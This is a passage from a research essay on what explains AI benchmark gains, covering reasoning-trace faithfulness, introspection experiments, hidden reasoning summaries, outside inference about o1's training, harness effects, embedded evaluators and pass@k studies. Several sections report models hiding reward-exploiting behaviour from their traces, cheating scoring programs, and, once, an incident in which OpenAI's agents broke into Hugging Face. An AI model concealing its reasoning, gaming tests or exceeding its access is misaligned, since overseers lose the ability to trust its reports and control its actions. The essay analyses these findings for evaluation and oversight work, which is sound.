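| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

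Claude Sonnet 4 found disclosure in 69.7% of cases overall, a much higher rate than Chen and colleagues found in their two models. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful.

These rates depend heavily on how the experimenter words the hints and counts disclosure. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in one study and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted more as acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed in the meantime. With the professor hint, almost every trace passed the keyword and panel checks, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified only about half as relying on the professor's opinion. A trace can mention the professor and then give an independent argument for the same answer, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as disclosure.

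Some of the apparent influence may also be chance. If a model changes its answer for an unrelated reason and picks one of the other three options at random, it will match the hint a third of the time. The hint had no influence in those cases, so there is none for the trace to mention, but they can still lower the model's score. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a chance match is much less likely, and by including only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

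Even with these doubts, the experiments show that an influence's absence from a trace can be poor evidence that it didn't affect the answer. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model used a leaked answer. Suppose also that the model's traces mention a leaked answer in 25% of the cases where it used one, and never otherwise. If the trace doesn't mention one, the probability that the model used it falls only to about 43%. With a disclosure rate of 90%, it would fall to about 9%. The investigator therefore needs to know the rate for that model and type of influence, and published rates vary too much to apply one model's rate to another.

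Two other results that Young cites are especially worrying for anyone trying to explain an improvement. Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1 and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, which are the kind that raise a score. Chen and colleagues found that when a model learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning, it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. If a new version of a product gained its extra points by exploiting flaws in a test, its traces might well contain ordinary-looking solutions.

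A hint experiment tests whether a trace leaves something out, but not whether the rest of the trace is accurate. A model that mentioned every hint could still describe incorrectly how it adds numbers.

### When a report depends on the internal state

To test whether a model can report on its own computation, the experimenter needs an internal state that is already known. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, created such states by planting concepts in the activations of Claude models. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded a model's activations while it processed a request to talk about bread, then subtracted the average activations for other words. He added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. In the prompt, he told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its network, and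 asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, set strict criteria for a model's report on its internal state. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on that state, so that a different state would have produced a different report. By contrast, a model can correctly call itself a language model just because it was trained to, without drawing on its internal state. The model also must not infer the answer from its own earlier output. Finally, it must represent internally that it is in that state, rather than just become more likely to write the word "bread". Lindsey says he has only indirect evidence for this last condition.

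Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the planted concept about 20% of the time, at the best strength and place in the network. When no concept was planted, the models Anthropic sells never claimed to detect one in 100 trials. Planting concepts also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

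Another of Lindsey's experiments bears on Sarkar's argument. The experimenters put the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense. When they asked about it afterwards, the model typically called the word an accident. But if they had also planted the pattern for "bread" in the activations before that word, the model said the word was intentional and gave a reason for choosing it. The explanation therefore drew on earlier activations, so some information about the process is available to the model. But the explanation was false, because the experimenters had chosen the word.

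Even in the best case, the model failed on about four trials in five. In one failure, after Lindsey had planted the concept "ocean", the model replied that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm. He also warns that the vivid details in successful replies may be made up. Naming a planted concept is also much easier than describing a method, so a model that can sometimes report "bread" might still be unable to report that it added two numbers by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit.

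Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent replies, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of trials, depending on where in the network the researchers planted the concept, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Its wrong guesses had little to do with the planted concept, and 74.8% of them were "apple". The researchers conclude that the models can notice that something unusual has happened without knowing what it was, and then fill in a likely word.

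They compare this with an influential 1977 theory of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people notice something about their own processing and make up the content afterwards. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use self-reports to explain performance, because they need the content to be accurate. Lederman and Mahowald also found that Qwen's answers depended strongly on the prompt. In one condition with a planted concept, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that at the same setting, so the researchers still think some of the detection is real.

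*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looked for the parts of the network responsible, mainly in Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. Some features respond to the planted pattern and suppress others that would produce the default answer, "no". Naming the concept relies on largely different parts, later in the network, which fits what Lederman and Mahowald found. Before post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the model reported detecting a concept about as often when none had been planted as when one had.

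Post-training can also hide the ability. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. A model's denial that it noticed anything may therefore reflect how its developer trained it to talk about itself.

Even a perfectly candid model may also be limited in how much of its computation it can report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes a set of internal patterns called the J-space, which Claude can put into words and use flexibly. For example, when "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to work out the country's capital or its currency. But most of what the model does, including recalling simple facts and using correct grammar, doesn't involve the J-space. When the researchers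 prevented Claude from using it, the model still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities. Reports might therefore be more informative about deliberate, multi-step reasoning than about routine steps such as adding two numbers. This is a guess, because a model that can put a pattern into words may still not describe it accurately when explaining how it solved a problem.

### Training a model to describe its own computation

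If ordinary training doesn't reward accurate self-reports, developers could add training that does. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tuned models to describe what their internal features represent and to predict how changes to their activations or inputs would affect them. After a small amount of training, a model explained its own computations more accurately than other models trained to explain those same computations. The researchers call this advantage privileged access, because the model seems to have information about itself that other models lack.

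*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts the result but offers a simpler explanation. It argues that a network already works with its own internal code, which a different network has to learn to translate. The advantage would then follow from the architecture and wouldn't be evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. An accurate report would still be useful to an investigator, whether or not it counted as introspection.

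Evidence is mixed on whether models know more about themselves than outsiders do. Lederman and Mahowald cite work by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a contrary result, in which models predicted their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token) no better than they predicted that of other models. An apparently introspective answer may therefore come from general knowledge about how such systems behave.

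Training can also produce reports that are correct for the wrong reason. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that a model simply fine-tuned on correct reports may learn to produce them without using the internal state they are supposed to describe. For instance, if a certain state nearly always accompanies a certain kind of question, the model can guess the state from the question. Developers can reduce this problem by artificially changing the state during training, so that only a model whose report depends on the state gets the report right. The paper demonstrated this with simple internal signals, which are much easier to report than how a model solved an olympiad problem.

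All of this training requires someone to know the correct description first, from internal measurements or interventions. A trained self-report may extend those measurements to new cases with little extra work, but it can't replace them. Training also requires access to the weights, so a customer can benefit only if the seller does the training and shows how well it worked.

### Summaries of hidden reasoning

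Customers of the largest companies usually can't read the full trace. When OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, it charged for the tokens in the trace but didn't show them. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, quotes the company's reasons. OpenAI wanted to be able to monitor the trace for signs that, for example, a model was manipulating a user. It thought this would work only if the model could write freely, so it didn't train the trace to follow its content policies. For that reason, it didn't want customers to see the trace. It also mentioned user experience and competitive advantage. Willison takes the latter to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals to train their own models on the traces.

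Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since begun withholding raw traces too, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI's safety argument has some merit, because training a trace to look acceptable may teach the model to leave out whatever looks bad. But OpenAI states that the argument assumes the trace is "faithful and legible", and the hint experiments give reasons to doubt that assumption.

OpenAI's chat interface instead showed a summary of the reasoning trace, written by a separate process. The trace may leave out something that influenced the answer, and the summary may leave out something that was in the trace. If a trace mentions the deciding factor in 70% of cases and the summary keeps it in 80% of those, the customer learns about it in only 56% of cases. When the factor is missing, the customer can't tell whether the trace or the summary left it out. A summary can also make the reasoning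 look more orderly than it was in the trace, by dropping failed attempts or presenting a lucky guess as an argument.

Young's data show that the text a customer sees can leave out much of what is in the trace. A rough keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of his 12 models' traces but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but the final answer to a multiple-choice question is often short and needn't repeat all the reasoning before it. A customer who saw only the final answers would usually have had no sign that the hints mattered. The figures don't measure how much a commercial summary leaves out, because Young compared traces with final answers.

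A recent mathematical result shows how easily people confuse a summary with a trace. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought and that anyone could look at it. The magazine points out that OpenAI had released a "rewritten summary", which two human experts produced with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model. Mathematicians can check the proof without knowing where it came from, but the summary is weak evidence about how the model found it, for instance whether the model adapted an argument from its training data or tried many approaches that failed.

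OpenAI's reasons for hiding traces from the public don't obviously apply to an outside examiner working under a confidentiality agreement. An examiner could read raw traces on the company's own machines, much as Casper and colleagues propose for weights, without giving competitors anything to copy. The examiner would no longer rely on a summary, but would still depend on how much the trace reveals. Traces may be revealing less in some models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor.

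## Deployed products observed from outside

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it published test scores, some example traces, a plot of accuracy against computation and a few sentences about training, but kept the method secret. Researchers elsewhere spent months trying to infer it, and one of them publicly reversed his conclusion, largely by rereading the same evidence. The episode is a useful test of outside inference because other teams soon built similar models and explained how they did it.

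### Four candidates for o1

Rush and Ritter's *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling* (2024) listed four training methods that could have produced o1. They drew on conversations with experts, published research and rumours from social media. OpenAI had written that a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and that the training was "highly data-efficient". Rush and Ritter took this to mean that training rewarded correct answers to checkable problems, that the model did its extra work within the chain of thought, and that the set of problems was limited. They also assumed that the product was a single language model and hadn't learned by copying experts' solutions. Each candidate method also had to account for OpenAI's example chains of thought, in which the model outlined plans, dropped failing approaches and questioned its own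 steps.

All four methods rely on a verifier, which returns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A problem from the slides helps show how the methods differ. Three baskets each hold 9 apples, 15 oranges and 14 bananas, and a fourth holds two fewer of each fruit. The first three contain 3 × 38 = 114 pieces of fruit and the fourth contains 32, so the total is 146. Suppose a model sometimes subtracts 2 only once, gets 36 for the fourth basket and answers 150.

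In guess and check, the developer samples many traces, keeps those that end in 146 and trains the model on them. The method is simple and had worked in earlier research, but Rush and Ritter knew of no evidence that it teaches a model to plan or to correct itself. It also searches inefficiently, because nothing steers a trace away from a mistake before the trace ends.

Process rewards provide that steering. A second model scores each step, so it can give "38 − 2 = 36" a low score before the wrong total appears. To train the scorer without having people label every step, a developer can sample many completions from a given step and count how often they reach the right answer. Once trained, the scorer needs no answer key, so it can also work on customers' questions. A developer could also merge it with the main model, which would then write both the steps and evaluations of them, much like the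 self-questioning in OpenAI's examples. Rush and Ritter weren't sure this would be enough for planning.

Search is the most elaborate candidate. Its model is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and shogi by playing against itself. Software tries several next steps, follows the promising ones, checks the final answers and trains both the language model and the guide on the results. In one version, Monte Carlo tree search, the software chooses which step to explore by finding the largest value of

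w/N + α√(ln M / N),

where N is the number of times it has tried the step, w is how many of those tries succeeded, M is the number of times it has tried the preceding step, and α sets how strongly it favours unfamiliar steps. Take α = 1 and M = 10. A step with 6 successes in 8 tries gets 0.75 + 0.54 = 1.29. A step with 1 success in 2 tries gets 0.50 + 1.07 = 1.57, so the software explores that one next, even though it has succeeded less often. Against search, Rush and Ritter listed its complexity, the cost of keeping many partial solutions open, and comments and rumours from OpenAI.

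The fourth candidate is learning to correct. The developer starts with a failed trace, such as the one that gives 150, searches for a continuation that fixes it and trains the model on the whole text, including the mistake. A related method solves a problem by tree search, then trains the model on a single text that includes both the abandoned branches and the successful one. Either could teach a model to correct itself, but the evidence was limited. The model might learn to ignore the mistakes in the training text, or those mistakes might not resemble its own.

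A customer would find these methods hard to tell apart. If a trace contains "wait, that's wrong", the model might have learned the phrase from a written-out search, a built-in scorer or corrected mistakes. Even if OpenAI used search heavily in training, the finished product might write one trace from start to finish without running any search software.

### A change of mind about search

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, at first thought that o1 was trained with process rewards and ran a shallow search when answering. At each step it would generate several candidates, and a verifier would choose among them. By December 2024 he had changed his mind. In *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, he argued that o1 was probably a model trained by reinforcement learning that produced one long chain of thought.

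In the new account, OpenAI trained the model on many problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics questions and code with tests, and rewarded it for the final answer. When the model kept failing, another language model might find where the trace went wrong and suggest a next step. The only search would be the trial and error of reinforcement learning, which ends before the product goes on sale.

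Lambert's experience with the model Tülu 3 gave this some support. His team had trained it with rewards based only on outcomes. When they kept training for much longer than was useful, the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one trace. So self-checking language can appear without search software or rewards for individual steps, although this doesn't tell us whether the checks improve the answers.

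Lambert said he had based his first account on taking OpenAI's communications at face value. One of his readers replied that doing so had led to the opposite conclusion, because OpenAI called o1 a model rather than a system and each published trace followed a single path. The company's few sentences were evidently too vague to show which conclusion was right.

### How different mechanisms could produce the same plot

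OpenAI had published two plots side by side, one showing o1's accuracy rising with the computation used in training and the other showing it rising with the computation used while answering. Developers choose how much training to do, so the pairing suggested that OpenAI could also choose how much computation o1 used on an answer. Such control fits the search explanation well, because an engineer can raise the number of candidates the software considers.

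Lambert realised that a model with no such control could produce the second plot:

1. Run the model many times on each question without changing any settings.
2. Record the number of tokens in each trace and whether the answer is right.
3. Group the traces by length, with enough traces from every question in each group.
4. Calculate the accuracy of each group and plot the groups in order of length.

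The table compares the two mechanisms using invented numbers. The search product makes one or more attempts, each of which uses 2,000 tokens and has an independent 30% chance of success. A perfect checker then returns a correct answer if any attempt produced one. The other product writes a single trace, and its longer traces happen to be right more often.

| Tokens per question | Search: number of attempts | Search: accuracy | Single trace: correct out of 100 in this group | Single trace: accuracy |
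|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 30% | 30 | 30% |
| 4,000 | 2 | 51% | 51 | 51% |
| 8,000 | 4 | 76% | 76 | 76% |

The points on the plot are identical. Response times might distinguish the products, because a model writing a single trace produces one token after another, so 8,000 tokens take about four times as long as 2,000, while software that makes four attempts at once takes little longer than it would for one. But the seller decides how to count the tokens and how much computing power to give each customer, so this test would depend on information from the seller.

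Some later evidence counts against Lambert's sorting explanation. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model and tried a similar kind of selection. They resampled answers until every trace fitted under a length limit, then raised the limit in stages from 3,500 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy fell as the limit rose. They suggest that short traces tend to come from attempts that started on the right track, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. Capping the length of traces isn't quite the same as grouping traces of similar length, and o1 may have behaved differently. Still, sorting their model's traces by length would probably have shown accuracy falling as length increased, whereas Lambert's explanation needs it to rise.

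This doesn't count against the single-trace account, because the same researchers found a way to control the length of a trace directly, which they call budget forcing. To shorten the reasoning, software cuts it off and prompts the model for a final answer. To lengthen it, the software suppresses the marker that would end the reasoning and adds the word "Wait", after which the model often rechecks its work. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", continued after the added "Wait" and corrected its answer to three. Accuracy rose as the trace got longer, then flattened after about six extensions. The researchers describe this result as the first reproduction of OpenAI's test-time curves, and it required no search over alternative traces.

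In a later discussion on Interconnects, Lambert reported anonymous tips from OpenAI that the plot's computation axis was misleading. He thought the axis might combine computation spent on answers with computation spent on training, but wasn't sure. Outsiders can't check the tips. If they are right, people had been proposing mechanisms to explain the plot while misunderstanding what its axis measured.

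### What OpenAI's staff could settle

OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, in December 2024. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles used to test o3, wrote that outsiders could only speculate about how it worked. He said it appeared to search through possible chains of thought while solving a problem, presumably guided by an evaluator model.

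Statements from OpenAI's staff suggested otherwise. Nat McAleese, a researcher there, wrote publicly that month that o1 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from scaling up the same kind of training. Lambert says that many people at OpenAI gave him "a nod of approval" when he withdrew his explanation based on search, and he maintained that o3 was simple too.

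These people could know things that customers can't, so their statements are better evidence than the style of a trace. But the statements were brief and informal, and colleagues who disagreed may have felt unable to say so because of confidentiality. The phrase "a language model trained with reinforcement learning" also doesn't specify the details of training, which could include process rewards or training on corrected mistakes. The statements are mainly evidence about whether search software runs inside the product, and that may vary between versions. For example, Lambert thinks the more expensive "pro" mode probably runs the model several times and returns the most common answer.

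### What R1 and s1 proved

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its R1 model rivalled an OpenAI model in mathematics and coding, and described how it was trained. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, an earlier version, R1-Zero, received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a reward for setting out its working in the required format. For R1, DeepSeek added a stage that rewarded the model for keeping to one language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese.

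Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the work for the journal *Nature*, explains the method with an example of 15 guesses per problem. If all 15 are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem, so the starting model has to be a fairly good guesser. With a 1% chance of success on each independent guess, at least one of the 15 will be right about 14% of the time. With a 10% chance, the figure is about 79%. (Whether such training teaches new abilities or draws out existing ones is a question for controlled training experiments.)

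As R1-Zero's training went on, the model wrote "wait" more often, and it used more tokens on complex problems than on easy ones. Rush and Ritter's main objection to guess and check was the lack of evidence that such a method leads to correction or planning. These results weakened that objection, because DeepSeek's closely related method produced at least the appearance of both.

Muennighoff and his colleagues used even less. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. Their results are below, alongside published scores for the other models.

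| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 without budget forcing | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with budget forcing | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 94.8% | 77.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

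The s1 model beat o1-preview in mathematics but was well behind it in science, and behind the full o1 on all three tests. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, budget forcing added two correct answers and fine-tuning added seven. Taking a majority vote over as many as 64 answers from the original Qwen model didn't match s1, so extra computation of that kind doesn't alone account for the gain from fine-tuning.

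However, the 1,000 examples of reasoning came from a closed Google model, Gemini Flash Thinking. The experiment therefore shows that a model can acquire this way of working from very few examples, but not that it's easy to produce the first model that works that way. DeepSeek's result may have a milder version of the same problem, since its researchers say the data used to train R1's starting model could have included outputs from OpenAI's or other companies' models, even if unintentionally.

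R1 and s1 show that simpler methods can produce similar gains in mathematics, but not that OpenAI used them. Suppose an investigator in 2024 thought OpenAI was equally likely to have tried a simple method or search, and was sure that search would work but gave the simple method a one in four chance of working. Given that o1 did work, the probability that OpenAI had used the simple method was 20%. If another team then showed that the simple method works, the probability would rise to 50%. Further demonstrations by other teams wouldn't change it, and only evidence about OpenAI could raise it further. Statements by OpenAI's staff are such evidence. Together with R1, they make it most likely that the ordinary o1 product generates one long trace, but they leave much more doubt about how OpenAI trained it.

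### One model with two harnesses

The dispute over o1 was hard to settle partly because outsiders couldn't change the harness, the software around the model. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, could change it for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how to succeed in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that, on the same day, the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

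The foundation uses the Standard harness, which doesn't favour any company's models, for like-for-like comparisons. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the record of a long task can exceed that limit, so the harness has to shorten or drop parts of the record. If a model discovers a rule on its tenth move and the harness later drops that part, the model may have to discover the rule again. OpenAI says the harness can affect how a system uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes.

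The model and the test were the same, so the change of harness accounts for the 37.2-point difference, apart from any random variation between runs. The score can't be divided into 62.7 points from the model and the rest from OpenAI's software, because the Standard harness is software too, and a third harness might have given a lower score than either. Astra may also have scored lower with the Standard harness because OpenAI had trained the model to work with different tools.

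The difference also doesn't show how much the same features would help another model. Suppose an older model scores 20% with the Standard harness. If it scores 57% with OpenAI's features, the features supply something that both models can use. If it scores only 22%, the features probably depend on an ability that Astra has and the older model lacks, such as deciding which discoveries are worth recording. The harness would then explain the difference between Astra's two scores, but not why Astra benefits much more than the older model, which would be due to the network.

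Comparing Astra's 99.9% with another model's Standard score would mix the effects of a different network and different software. To explain the improvement, an investigator therefore needs both models' scores with both harnesses, and would learn more by switching off the context-management features one at a time.

### When the score depends on what counts as success

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which differed in how METR scored the model's cheating. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Cheating here means getting the scoring program to accept an attempt without doing the task as intended. METR didn't consider the figures robust.

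An invented example shows why the choice matters. A model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person eight hours. It solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. If an evaluator counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 40%, so the time horizon is probably below eight hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%. If the evaluator leaves out the attempts with cheating, the rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%. In both of these cases, the horizon is above eight hours.

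No single way of scoring attempts in which the model cheated is always right. Counting them as failures may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly but found an easier way. An evaluator who leaves them out assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is too hard. An evaluator could also close the loophole and rerun the tasks, but only if they notice the cheating. If a newer model cheats more often, part of its apparent gain may come from the scoring rule.

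OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, found that models had seen some of its problems in training. It also found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems examined had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The Decoder reported both findings in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

### What partial opening has allowed

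DeepSeek's paper was peer-reviewed and published in *Nature* in September 2025, which is rare for an AI company's model. Kambhampati told Science News that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", so that other researchers could check and improve its methods. The review opened much of the outer box, but even DeepSeek's researchers couldn't rule out that the training data contained other companies' outputs.

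The inner box also remained largely opaque. Kambhampati doubts that R1's traces correspond to the steps by which it solves a problem, partly because its training rewarded any trace that reached the right answer, including the dead ends. He also says it is impossible in general to tell whether a system solved a reasoning problem by reasoning or from memory. That may be true when the only evidence is scores on a fixed test, but it is too strong for a model like R1, because researchers can intervene on its weights.

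In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give embedded outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Both companies have since begun, on quite different terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company wants evaluators to see it and publish reasoned conclusions.

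The first results show the limits of this arrangement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching them. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Readers therefore can't check METR's reasoning, but publishing everything wouldn't have settled the question either.

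OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes others in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training.

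| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems and information relevant to risk | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether training encourages models to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI can withhold information and selects the staff they may speak to |
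| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, using checkpoints and records of the model's attempts | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment | Six weeks; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models, mainly to monitor and debug training | Works primarily for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

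Critics say this falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo can publish information from its conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

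Time is a further constraint. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes an earlier investigation at OpenAI, after the company's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which are themselves opaque. They acknowledged that these agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' outputs often lacked key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

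OpenAI's assessors study safety, and none has the job of explaining why a new model scores higher. But METR has access to checkpoints from a single training run, which would suit that question well. METR could give each checkpoint the same new problems, with the same harness and token limit. Any rise in the score between checkpoints would then have to come from the training in between, since the pretraining and software would be the same. Records of the model's attempts during training might also show whether it had practised on similar problems. METR's agreement with OpenAI covers alignment and monitoring, so METR would probably need broader terms to make this comparison.

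## Training experiments that test where a gain comes from

A researcher who can download a model's weights can test the cause of a gain directly by training the model twice, changing only one part of the training. Suppose one run rewards correct answers and the other rewards answers by coin toss, with the same starting weights, questions and number of updates. Any difference in score then comes from the information in the rewards or from chance, and repeating both runs with different random choices shows how much scores vary by chance. Engineers call the experiment an ablation when the change removes a part.

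Since DeepSeek published its method for R1, researchers have run many training experiments to test whether reinforcement learning on checkable answers teaches a model new reasoning or elicits what it could already do. This training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In GRPO, the most common version, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and training makes answers with above-average reward for the group more likely and the others less likely.

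### Giving the model many attempts

An average score can't separate teaching from elicitation, because a model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts scores almost the same as one that never solves it. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

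Here is an invented example with two problems.

| | Chance on problem 1 | Chance on problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 1% | 1.5% | 75% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

With 100 attempts, the base model has an 87% chance of solving problem 1 and a 63% chance of solving problem 2. The trained model is almost certain to solve problem 1 but never solves problem 2, so it can solve fewer problems than the base model even though its ordinary score is twenty times higher.

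Nobody knows p in practice, so researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so pass@2 is 50%.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and picture-based problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models generally caught up and often overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts.

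They also followed one training run over time, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and problems from a collection of olympiad-level mathematics.

| Training steps | Practice problems: pass@1 | Practice problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
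| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, the model improved by 16 points on the problems it trained on but by only 3 on new ones, while its pass@256 fell on both. The early losses in pass@256 are tiny, however: three of the six training algorithms tested ended slightly above the base model at k = 256 on the new problems, and all six did on MATH500, an easier test. So the claim that base models always do better at large k is too strong. But across the algorithms, a large gain with one attempt came with almost no gain with 256.

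The researchers also checked other explanations, including that the base model might just be guessing. Guessing has almost no chance of working in programming, where an answer has to pass a whole set of tests, yet the base models caught up with the trained models there too. In mathematics, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one sound argument for 24 of the 25 hard problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the much harder AIME 2024 problems, the figures were 5 of 6 (leaving out one unclear case) and 4 of 6, but these samples are too small to support a firm conclusion.

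Training also makes a model's answers less varied, so the trained model may still have the lost solutions but sample them less often. Yue and colleagues raised its randomness setting until its outputs were about as varied as the base model's. It improved slightly but still did worse than the base model at large k.

Pass@k can detect new ability, as a comparison with distillation shows. Distillation fine-tunes a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, and a distilled 7-billion-weight model beat its base at every k. If every kind of training had produced the same crossing curves, pass@k would have been of little use for telling where a gain comes from.

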